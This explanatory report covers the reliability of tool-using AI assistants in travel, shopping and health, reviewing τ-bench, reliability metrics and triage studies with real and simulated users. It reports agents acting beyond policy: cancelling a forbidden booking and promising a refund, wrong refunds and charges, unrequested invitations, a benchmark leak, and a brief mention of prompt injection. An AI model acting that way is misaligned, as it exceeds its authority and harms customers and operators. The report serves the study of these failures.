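# Safety and reliability of tool-using AI assistants that help consumers decide

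## What these assistants are and what people use them for

A tool-using AI assistant is a product in which a language model talks with a user and can use other software to look up information or carry out tasks. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can discuss air fares in general, but with access to an airline's booking system it can look up what a passenger paid and, with the right permissions, issue a refund. Companies now offer such assistants to the public, and people use them for decisions about health, money, travel and purchases.

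Companies usually test these products before release, but some that pass still give bad advice or take wrong actions once the public uses them. This is partly because the model is only one component of the product, and much can go wrong in the other components and in how the components interact.

### How an assistant produces a reply

When a user sends a message, the software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input. This input contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the company offering the assistant), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The harness typically resends the earlier conversation each time because the model retains nothing between runs.

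The model then outputs either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to other software, such as `find_booking(code="K7Q2MX")`. The model only writes the request, and the harness either runs it or blocks it. If the harness runs the request, it adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This cycle, which developers call the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a reply for the user with no tool call.

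An assistant may go through the loop once or a dozen times to answer a question, and the steps are not fixed in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the announcement of a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, the system can handle the same task differently each time because it plans as it goes and chooses its own tools. This flexibility makes the product useful for requests its designers did not foresee, but it also means that one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

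The served system is everything that produces the reply a user sees: the model, harness, system prompt, tools, any input or output filters, and the hardware it runs on. A test of the model alone covers one part of this system.

### The parties

Four parties matter in most cases. The model developer trains the model. The operator offers the assistant to the public, writes the system prompt and chooses the tools. The seller supplies whatever the user may buy. The user asks the questions and bears the consequences.

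One company can hold several of these roles. An airline that rents a model from a developer and puts it in its own app is both operator and seller. It has a financial stake in the advice, because giving a customer a seat on a half-empty plane costs it much less than a cash refund. A shop can also sell through another company's assistant. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) describes a partnership between Walmart and Google to bring Walmart's products into conversations with Gemini, Google's assistant. Google is then both developer and operator, and Walmart is the seller. A shopper who gets a bad recommendation in such a conversation may not know whom to blame.

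### Informing, recommending and acting

An assistant can give information, recommend a choice or carry the choice out. If a passenger's flight is cancelled, for example, it can tell her that she can get a refund, advise her to take it, or file the claim for her. The more she delegates, the less of the decision stays with her. She has to weigh the facts herself if the assistant only gives her information, but if it makes a recommendation, she only has to agree or disagree. Once it has acted, she can only notice a mistake and try to undo it.

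The line between informing and recommending is unclear. An assistant that lists three flights out of forty has in effect recommended those three, however neutral its wording. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* similarly observes that in retail, the AI has already narrowed the selection by the time a shopper reaches a product page.

The line between recommending and acting is much clearer, and consumers seem to care about it. When the research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January 2026, at most 11% were willing to let AI make a purchase decision, even for low-stakes goods like household supplies. SalesTechStar's *Gartner Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help* reports that 31% in the same survey would let AI narrow the choices for household supplies. The sample is small, but other polls point the same way. Practical Ecommerce cites a survey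 by the marketing company Omnisend in which only about 8% of US respondents were fully comfortable with AI completing a transaction. It also cites an Ipsos poll of 1,500 US adults from February 2026, in which 27% of Generation Z respondents would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval.

A single product can cover all three degrees. ChatGPT agent can research a trip, propose an itinerary and book it. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT catalogue of such systems, users can pause or stop it at any time, and certain steps, such as checking out a shopping cart, need their input. At other points it may ask for feedback and, in some cases, carry on if it gets none. So the degree of delegation can change in the middle of a task, possibly without the user noticing.

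How much a user delegates is separate from how much is at stake. A decision is consequential if the user could lose health, money, legal rights or access to a service, and if it is also hard to reverse. An assistant that orders the wrong washing powder has acted on the user's behalf, but the user can return it. An assistant that only gives information may affect a far more serious decision. The polling company Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI health information had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. Gallup projects that this represents about 14 million US adults. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, so the figure does not measure how many people were harmed.

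### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an airline cancels a Friday evening flight to Denver. One passenger paid $420 for her ticket and has to be at a wedding there at 2 p.m. on Saturday. This fictional airline lets her either take a free seat on another of its flights within a week or get the fare refunded to her card. If she accepts a new seat, she gives up the refund. She opens the airline's app and asks the assistant which option to choose.

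1. She writes that her flight is off and asks which option is better, but does not mention the wedding. An error has become possible before any software has run, because nobody could answer well from what she wrote.

2. The harness builds the input from her message, her account details, the system prompt and the list of tools. The system prompt might contain last year's refund rules. It might also contain an instruction to offer rebooking first, which suits the airline. In a long conversation, the harness might drop early messages to save space, and with them a fact that she has already given.

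3. The model produces a tool call for her booking and another for the refund rules. It could put the wrong booking code in the call. It could also make no call at all and answer from what its training text contained about airlines in general.

4. The results come back. The search of the airline's help pages might return the rules for passengers who cancel of their own accord, who get nothing. A page from outside the airline could contain text that somebody planted there for the model to follow as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

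5. At this point the assistant should ask when she needs to be in Denver. It might instead assume that she has no deadline, or that getting there matters more to her than the money. Here it asks, and she tells it about the wedding.

6. A flight search turns up one seat, leaving at 6:10 on Saturday morning and landing in good time. The assistant recommends it. The model could have misread 6:10 a.m. as 6:10 p.m., or left out that accepting the seat ends her right to a refund. Even if the reply is right and complete, she might misunderstand it.

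7. She tells the assistant to go ahead, and the model produces a call to rebook her. The call could contain the wrong date. If the booking system is slow to respond, the harness might send the call twice and leave her with two seats. Or somebody else may have taken the seat while she was making up her mind.

8. The assistant confirms that she is on the 6:10 flight. If the rebooking failed and the reply reports success anyway, she will find out at the airport. Anyone checking the exchange afterwards would have to look in the booking system, since the conversation reads the same either way.

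The failure to ask in step 5 is easy to overlook because the answer that follows can sound sensible. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) measured this failure in medicine, using 500 cases in which a patient discloses symptoms bit by bit. At each point, 11 models saw only what the patient had disclosed so far. Another model classified each response as asking for more information or as recommending home care, a visit to a clinician, or urgent care. When the right action was to ask, only 33.5% of responses did so. The models were instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, and the words "action-oriented" may have discouraged questions. Triage is also harder than dealing with a cancelled flight. Still, the typical mistake was to recommend care before getting the facts that the recommendation depended on, and a travel assistant could make the same mistake by not asking about a wedding.

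Small error rates also add up over a chain like this. If each of the eight steps goes right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the whole exchange goes right 0.98⁸ of the time, or about 85%. The 98% is made up, and real steps are neither equally risky nor independent. An earlier error is sometimes caught at a later step, as when the passenger spots a wrong date before she agrees. But she can only do that before step 7, because from then on the decision is no longer hers.

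### Products and their users

Shopping assistants already connect to customers' accounts. According to ConsumerAffairs, Walmart's planned service in Gemini would link product suggestions to a customer's cart, purchase history and membership benefits, and could arrange delivery from a local store, within 30 minutes for some orders. Walmart has also announced an integration with ChatGPT. General-purpose assistants are starting to do the same. In September 2026, OpenAI announced "dots", a line of personal assistant agents meant to rival Meta's Muse (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*).

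In health, OpenAI has ChatGPT Health and Microsoft has Copilot Health. ChatGPT Health recommends how urgently users should seek care based on the symptoms they describe, and health decisions are often consequential.

Most surveys of use measure "AI" or "chatbots" in general, so their figures cover more than the tool-using assistants described here. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about a quarter used chatbots daily.

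The latest figures on shopping come from the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade association. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026) reports that 49% of holiday shoppers in the federation's November 2026 survey planned to use AI for their shopping, including 68% of Generation Z and 23% of baby boomers. Around two in five of the Gen Z and millennial users described AI as a shopping assistant that stays with them throughout, and some shoppers use it for the final decision as well as for gift ideas and deals. Bisaha reports a higher federation figure, 59%, for the Thanksgiving weekend alone. Both figures measure intentions, and people who use an assistant don't always follow its suggestions. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) covers research which found that consumers reject about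 six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), another Pew study, is the fullest recent health survey. Of the 3,488 US adults who answered in June 2026, 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Among the health users, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. Operators can therefore expect people to keep coming back, but the figure is poor evidence of accuracy, since patients often can't tell a good answer from a plausible one.

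Other polls gave similar figures, and the differences are probably due to question wording. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults turn to AI chatbots for health information at least monthly. The investment firm Rock Health polled 8,000 adults in December 2025 and got 32%, double its 2024 figure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Rock Health ran its poll before ChatGPT Health or Copilot Health existed. Young people are still the heaviest users in Pew's data, but NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the largest increases among people aged 45 and over and first-time AI users.

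Few people turn to AI first for health information. YouGov found that 11% of millennials and 5% of baby boomers and older people do. Many seem to use it when deciding whether to see a health professional. In a 2026 KFF poll that Hua and colleagues cite, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before making that decision. Hua and colleagues also cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or a particular condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

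## Reliability as distinct from average accuracy

Developers usually summarize an assistant's test results as its average accuracy, the share of tasks it completed correctly. An assistant that got 90 of 100 tasks right has an accuracy of 90%. That figure doesn't show whether the assistant would get the same 90 right if it repeated the test, or whether a typo in a request would make it fail. It also doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the ten failures, or whether customers would lose a few minutes or a few thousand dollars because of them.

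*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into these four parts. They come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average isn't enough. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

An assistant is consistent if it gets the same result each time it handles the same request under the same conditions. If two passengers with identical tickets ask for a refund and only one gets it, the assistant is inconsistent. Consistency isn't always desirable, since a shopper who asks for gift ideas twice may want different ones.

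Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. A tool may time out, a database may start returning dates in a new format, or a customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions and cap the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9.

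An assistant is predictable if users can tell from its stated confidence when it is likely to fail. Part of predictability is calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers an assistant gives with 80% confidence are right.

Bounded harm means that failures stay tolerable. Rabanser and colleagues call it safety, in a narrow sense, and compute it by multiplying the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the product from 1. Counting completed tasks can't replace this measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of unauthorised side effects, includes a request to move a meeting to 11 a.m. An agent could move the meeting correctly but also send outside partners new invitations that nobody asked for.

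Engineers traditionally define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to AI agents, because people can ask them almost anything and often disagree about what counts as a failure. They present their own measures as a working substitute.

### Measuring success over repeated attempts

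Suppose that an assistant has a probability p of succeeding at a given task each time it tries. Three measures summarise p across a set of tasks:

```
pass@k              = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k              = average over tasks of p^k
outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)^2
```

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate ten solutions, test them all and keep one that works. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer service, where each attempt serves a different customer. When k = 1, both measures equal average accuracy.

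Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, and this method overstates pass^2 on average. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

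Outcome consistency is 1 for a task on which the assistant always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task on which it succeeds half the time. An assistant that fails every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is only meaningful alongside accuracy. Estimates from a small number of runs also tend to be too high. If the assistant has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task, the true value is 0.64, but estimates from five runs average about 0.71.

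### Two assistants that average 90%

Suppose an airline's customers make ten kinds of request, all equally common, and the airline can choose between two assistants. The erratic assistant has a 90% chance of success on every kind. The steady assistant always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, which is refunds for tickets bought partly with a gift card.

| | Erratic assistant | Steady assistant |
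|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

In 1,000 conversations, each assistant fails about 100 times. If the airline knows about the steady assistant's gift-card problem, it can hand off those 100 conversations to its staff, and the other 900 will go right. If it uses the erratic assistant and hands off 100 conversations at random, about 90 failures remain among the other 900.

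But if nobody has noticed the gift-card problem, the steady assistant may be worse for the public. It fails every customer with such a ticket, and retrying doesn't help. A customer of the erratic assistant who spots a mistake and tries again has a 90% chance of getting the right result, so retries could cut 100 failures to about 10. Retrying only works for mistakes that customers notice and can undo, and in consequential decisions they often can't do either.

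So the steady assistant is safer if the operator can foresee its failures, and possibly more dangerous if not. A single test of a gift-card refund will expose its fault, but only if somebody thought to include one. The erratic assistant will get through one test of each of the ten kinds of request without a mistake about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the airline might then release it on the strength of a perfect score.

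Even when failures follow no pattern across kinds of request, operators can sometimes foresee them in individual conversations. If the erratic assistant reported low confidence just when it was about to go wrong, the airline could hand off those conversations. This requires discrimination, meaning that successes get higher confidence than failures. Calibration doesn't guarantee it. An assistant that reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing which conversations to hand off. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence, which would be 50% of the time if confidence were assigned at random.

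The stakes also depend on how much the user delegates. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful when a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone.

### τ-bench and its simulated customers

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench (tau-bench) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The benchmark has 115 tasks at a fictional shop and 50 at a fictional airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer from a script that the tested agent can't see. A tester can therefore run the same request many times, with the customer wording it differently each time.

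In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, her script is to choose whichever saves more money. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the shop's database. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the single correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the required facts, here two amounts of money. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This scoring is quick and objective, but it misses some faults. An agent that processed the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still score 1.

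Of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, solving 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight trials, was just under 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only sometimes.

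Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the system prompt to see how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's retail score only fell to 56.8%, which suggests that it had mostly been using common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Good results from a shop with ordinary rules may therefore be a poor guide for an operator whose rules are unusual.

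The simulated customers are also imperfect, since some approve a recommended product without checking that it has the features they asked for. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers do this too and that agents have to cope with it.

The answer keys were a bigger problem. Princeton researchers publish test results for AI agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), and its *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to the page, some keys required agents to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling, and others had the wrong passenger details. Some tasks used dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four separate attempts to find such faults, two by people and two by language models that read the transcripts of failed runs.

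Faulty answer keys affect the measures in different ways. If a key wrongly requires a forbidden cancellation, an agent that refuses it in all five runs gets five failures, which lowers its accuracy but leaves its outcome consistency at 1. If the agent was also confident, the test wrongly counts it as overconfident. This fits what Rabanser and colleagues found when they dropped the 24 tasks. Accuracy rose significantly, calibration improved a great deal, and consistency didn't reliably change.

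### Newer versions and late-2026 scores

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), its main addition was 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in real technical support. Another extension, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers more varied personalities and adds telehealth tasks. *CAST* (2026), which trains agents to call tools more reliably, still uses pass^k on both τ-bench and τ-trait.

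Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026. In its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, Sierra says that the new version corrects many of the old tasks, partly thanks to an audit by Amazon, and adds voice calls and a fictional bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's 97 tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules and some of its tools in 698 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it instead because of the policy for that card and its recent transactions.

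The best model tested averaged 25.5%, and no model scored above 13.4% on pass^4. Giving the models exactly the documents they needed raised the best average only to 39.7%, so searching was not the only difficulty. Scores have since risen quickly. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. Voice agents improved even faster: Sierra's *τ-voice* reports a rise from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models.

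The airline tasks now distinguish less well between strong models. GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on 20 November 2026 in *τ²-Bench* results from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers. The top 50 entries all scored between 73.9% and 80.0%, and many vary by two or three points from run to run, so their exact order means little.

OpenRouter also notes that one task requires the agent to report a saving of $23,553 and counts the exact figure of $23,552.50 as wrong, and that an agent can pass other tasks by doing nothing, because the right action is to refuse. In one of these, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. The small model GPT-4o mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the booking and promised a refund of $208.

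Both leaderboards rank models by average success. OpenRouter also publishes how much a model's total score varies between runs, but that is a poor guide to consistency. If one task succeeds in the first run and fails in the second, while another does the reverse, the total stays the same even though the outcome changed for two customers.

### Fifteen models under repeated testing

Rabanser and colleagues carried out the broadest of these reliability studies. They tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026 on GAIA and the 26 airline tasks without known faults. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps.

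Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. Some variation remains even then, for example from rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways that imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. In separate runs, they made tools fail at random, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also acted as an LLM judge, a model that grades another system's conversations, and checked for broken rules.

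The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety, which is reported separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a good average. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, possibly because open-ended questions offer more ways to go wrong.

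Consistency hardly improved. Even recent models often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. They tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

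Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but most models remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved on average on those tasks but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Skipping the airline tasks on which a model stated the least confidence would have raised accuracy only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. For the other models, an airline that used stated confidence to choose which conversations to hand off would have done about as well choosing at random.

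Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but the tool test may have been too easy. In the researchers' published pseudocode, 20% of tool calls trigger a fault. The harness then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about one fault in ten remains. If the experiments followed this code, only about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the model. The models handled reworded requests less well. Most of the leading ones managed on the airline tasks, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run the wrong web search and build later steps on the mistake.

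The most recent models broke fewer rules, and severe breaches were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, ahead of unauthorised changes, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who wanted exceptions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) paper gives examples from earlier airline tests. One agent refunded $200 for a delay instead of the $100 set by the rules. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page explains that this agent was later removed from the leaderboard because its built-in examples contained tasks from the test. The leak should have improved the agent's results, so it is no reason to discount the errors.

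The study ran each model through 26 airline tasks five times, and those 130 conversations are too few to learn much about rare disasters. The researchers used only one harness per benchmark, and the LLM judge can make mistakes. None of the models dates from the second half of 2026, so today's best may do better. The finding that seems least likely to change is that some parts of reliability improved along with accuracy and others mostly didn't.

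### Repeatable and still wrong

Operators can make an assistant's answers more repeatable by lowering the temperature. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested whether this also makes health advice safer. He gave GPT-4o mini symptom descriptions in Japanese, paired with profiles of fictional people who differed in age, income and anxiety. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from waiting and resting to calling an ambulance. Harada collected 3,342 valid answers, some at a temperature of 1 and some at zero.

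The model did well with mild and moderate symptoms, where its main recommendation always fell within the broad range Harada had set in advance. The urgent cases included a sudden severe headache, swollen lips with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was hard to stop. For all three, the acceptable actions were going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance, but at a temperature of zero the model most often recommended self-care for each.

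Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made the recommendations for urgent cases much more repeatable but no safer. The average share of runs that agreed with the most common answer rose from 0.44 to 0.91 with one prompt and from 0.46 to 0.93 with the other. At temperature 0, every recommendation was too weak. At temperature 1, 100% were too weak with one prompt and 99.7% with the other.

Outcome consistency would have been close to 1 at both temperatures because the model failed nearly every time. Agreement was low at the higher temperature because the model switched between several recommendations that were all too weak. An operator who tracked only repeatability would have seen a great improvement at the lower temperature, but it would not have helped a patient with a swelling throat.

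The result does not show how often current health assistants miss emergencies. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and it was prompted to behave as a layperson and avoid treatment advice, which may have made it less likely to send people to hospital. Only six scenarios were urgent, and Harada based the acceptable actions on Japanese triage literature without having clinicians judge the individual cases.

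Like the steady assistant, the model fails on a recognisable group of cases. Once an operator knows this, it can direct anyone who mentions urgent symptoms to emergency care before the model answers. The model's answers also often included advice to act immediately even while recommending self-care, so a program could flag some of the failures. But the operator has to test urgent cases separately to discover any of this, because the same model would have had a high average on a test set made up mostly of mild complaints.

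### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to an operator. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which people can identify and keep the model from attempting, while the other fails on different tasks each time. This difference would disappear with perfect accuracy, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that developers should therefore just make models more capable and let reliability follow. They accept it for a model with perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder tasks as models improve.

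Princeton HAL's results for the 26 airline tasks support the distinction between reliability and average accuracy. Two agents with similar accuracies, 67.7% and 65.4%, had outcome consistencies of 0.54 and 0.31, though with so few tasks, chance may explain some of the gap. An agent with an accuracy of only 32.1% had one of the highest consistencies, 0.69, because it kept failing the same tasks.

The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, at least for consistency. If average accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, about the level of the best airline scores, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99%, it is at least 0.96, so two models with that accuracy can differ only slightly in consistency.

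No such limit applies to robustness or harm. A model that gets 99% of neatly written test requests right may do much worse with hurried ones. Even at 99% accuracy, an operator with a million conversations a month would have 10,000 failures, which could be misspelled names on a receipt or refunds sent to the wrong card.

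## Good answers from the model and poor decisions by its users

Tests such as τ-bench score what an assistant does, but when an assistant only informs or recommends, the user still makes the decision. Such an assistant can pass every test of its answers and still leave its users no better off, because a correct answer helps only if the user supplies the relevant facts, picks the right advice out of the reply and acts on it.

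A model's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer when a tester supplies all the facts, which is different from how often people who consult it make the right choice. Measuring the quality of users' decisions requires real people and a control group, since some people would have chosen well without help.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both the model's answers and its users' decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain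 each case. The researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

The study's 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each imagined having the symptoms in one or two of the scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was in the key.

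The share of cases with at least one relevant condition fell at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. That rate fell by about 26 percentage points because the models saw only what participants told them, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. The larger drop therefore came after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen.

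Part of that second loss occurred because participants named fewer conditions than the models suggested, an average of 1.33 per conversation compared with 2.21. But participants were also poor at choosing. Of the conditions they named, 38.7% were on the doctors' list, compared with 34.0% of those the models suggested, so somebody picking from the suggestions at random would have done nearly as well.

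The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model, which implies that about 45% of the control group named one.

By contrast, the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong answer. Participants with a model chose correctly in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

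Bean and colleagues say on their project page that their study shows people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits the result for naming conditions, but it is too strong for the choice of care, where the models made no detectable difference. Choosing the right care matters more to a patient than having a name for the illness.

The participants were also acting. A person with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has a stronger reason to read carefully, but may be too frightened or ill to do so. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

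### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. The airline passenger who doesn't mention the wedding makes the same mistake, but a patient may not even know that a symptom such as a stiff neck matters.

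The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In two others they focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended that a participant in the UK call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency department. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the message that got the right advice, which described the worst headache ever and twice called its onset sudden. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. A doctor who heard about a severe headache would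 ask how it began rather than rely on the patient to mention it.

Some participants made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seem to have judged the advice by how human it sounded, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others coped well. One withheld a symptom and used it to check the model's suggestions, and some steered the conversation away from a mistake. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how common each behaviour is.

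### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and gave them to the same three models. The models mostly scored above the 60% that human candidates need to pass. These scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the participants who used that model got the matching scenario right.

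An exam question already contains the relevant facts in medical language, and usually little else, so the model doesn't have to interview a patient. The model picks an option, and nobody has to understand or act on the answer. The test therefore omits both stages at which the participants lost information.

Simulated users should in principle be better, because they hold a conversation. The researchers repeated their experiment with a language model in place of each participant. They told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, describe the scenario in everyday words and invent no symptoms. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions, ten times for each combination of scenario and model.

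A simulated user is a valid substitute for real people if it gets similar average results, varies as much as they do, and finds the same cases hard. These simulated patients fell short in all three respects:

- They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, against under 34.5% for people. They chose the right level of care in 57.3%, against about 43%.
- In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real participants were much more divided.
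- Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. When the simulated success rate for the level of care was 10 points higher, the human rate was only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions there was no relationship at all.

With ten scenarios per model, the estimates behind the last point are imprecise, but the gap in average results is too large to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that the simulated patient has access to the full scenario throughout, and doesn't forget symptoms or skim long replies. Telling it that it has no medical knowledge also doesn't remove what it learned in training, so it may recognise a good suggestion that a real patient would overlook.

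This also limits what developers can learn from the simulated customers in τ-bench. Simulated customers are useful for testing whether an agent follows a refund policy over many runs, and offline scores have tracked live results in some customer-service systems. They are much weaker evidence about whether a real customer would understand the policy well enough to choose between a refund and a new flight. A developer could make simulated patients more forgetful, but would still need data from real people to know how forgetful to make them.

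### Newer models and better-trained users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge, generate better questions when prompted to, and produce clearer text. But the gap between the models' answers and users' decisions has not necessarily narrowed, because a model that performs better on its own can also widen it.

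*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a larger, completed trial with somewhat newer models. In it, 6,360 adults in mainland China each read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and chose a level of care. They then consulted either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two answers shows whether the tool changed anyone's mind, which Bean and colleagues' design could not do. The entry lists no results.

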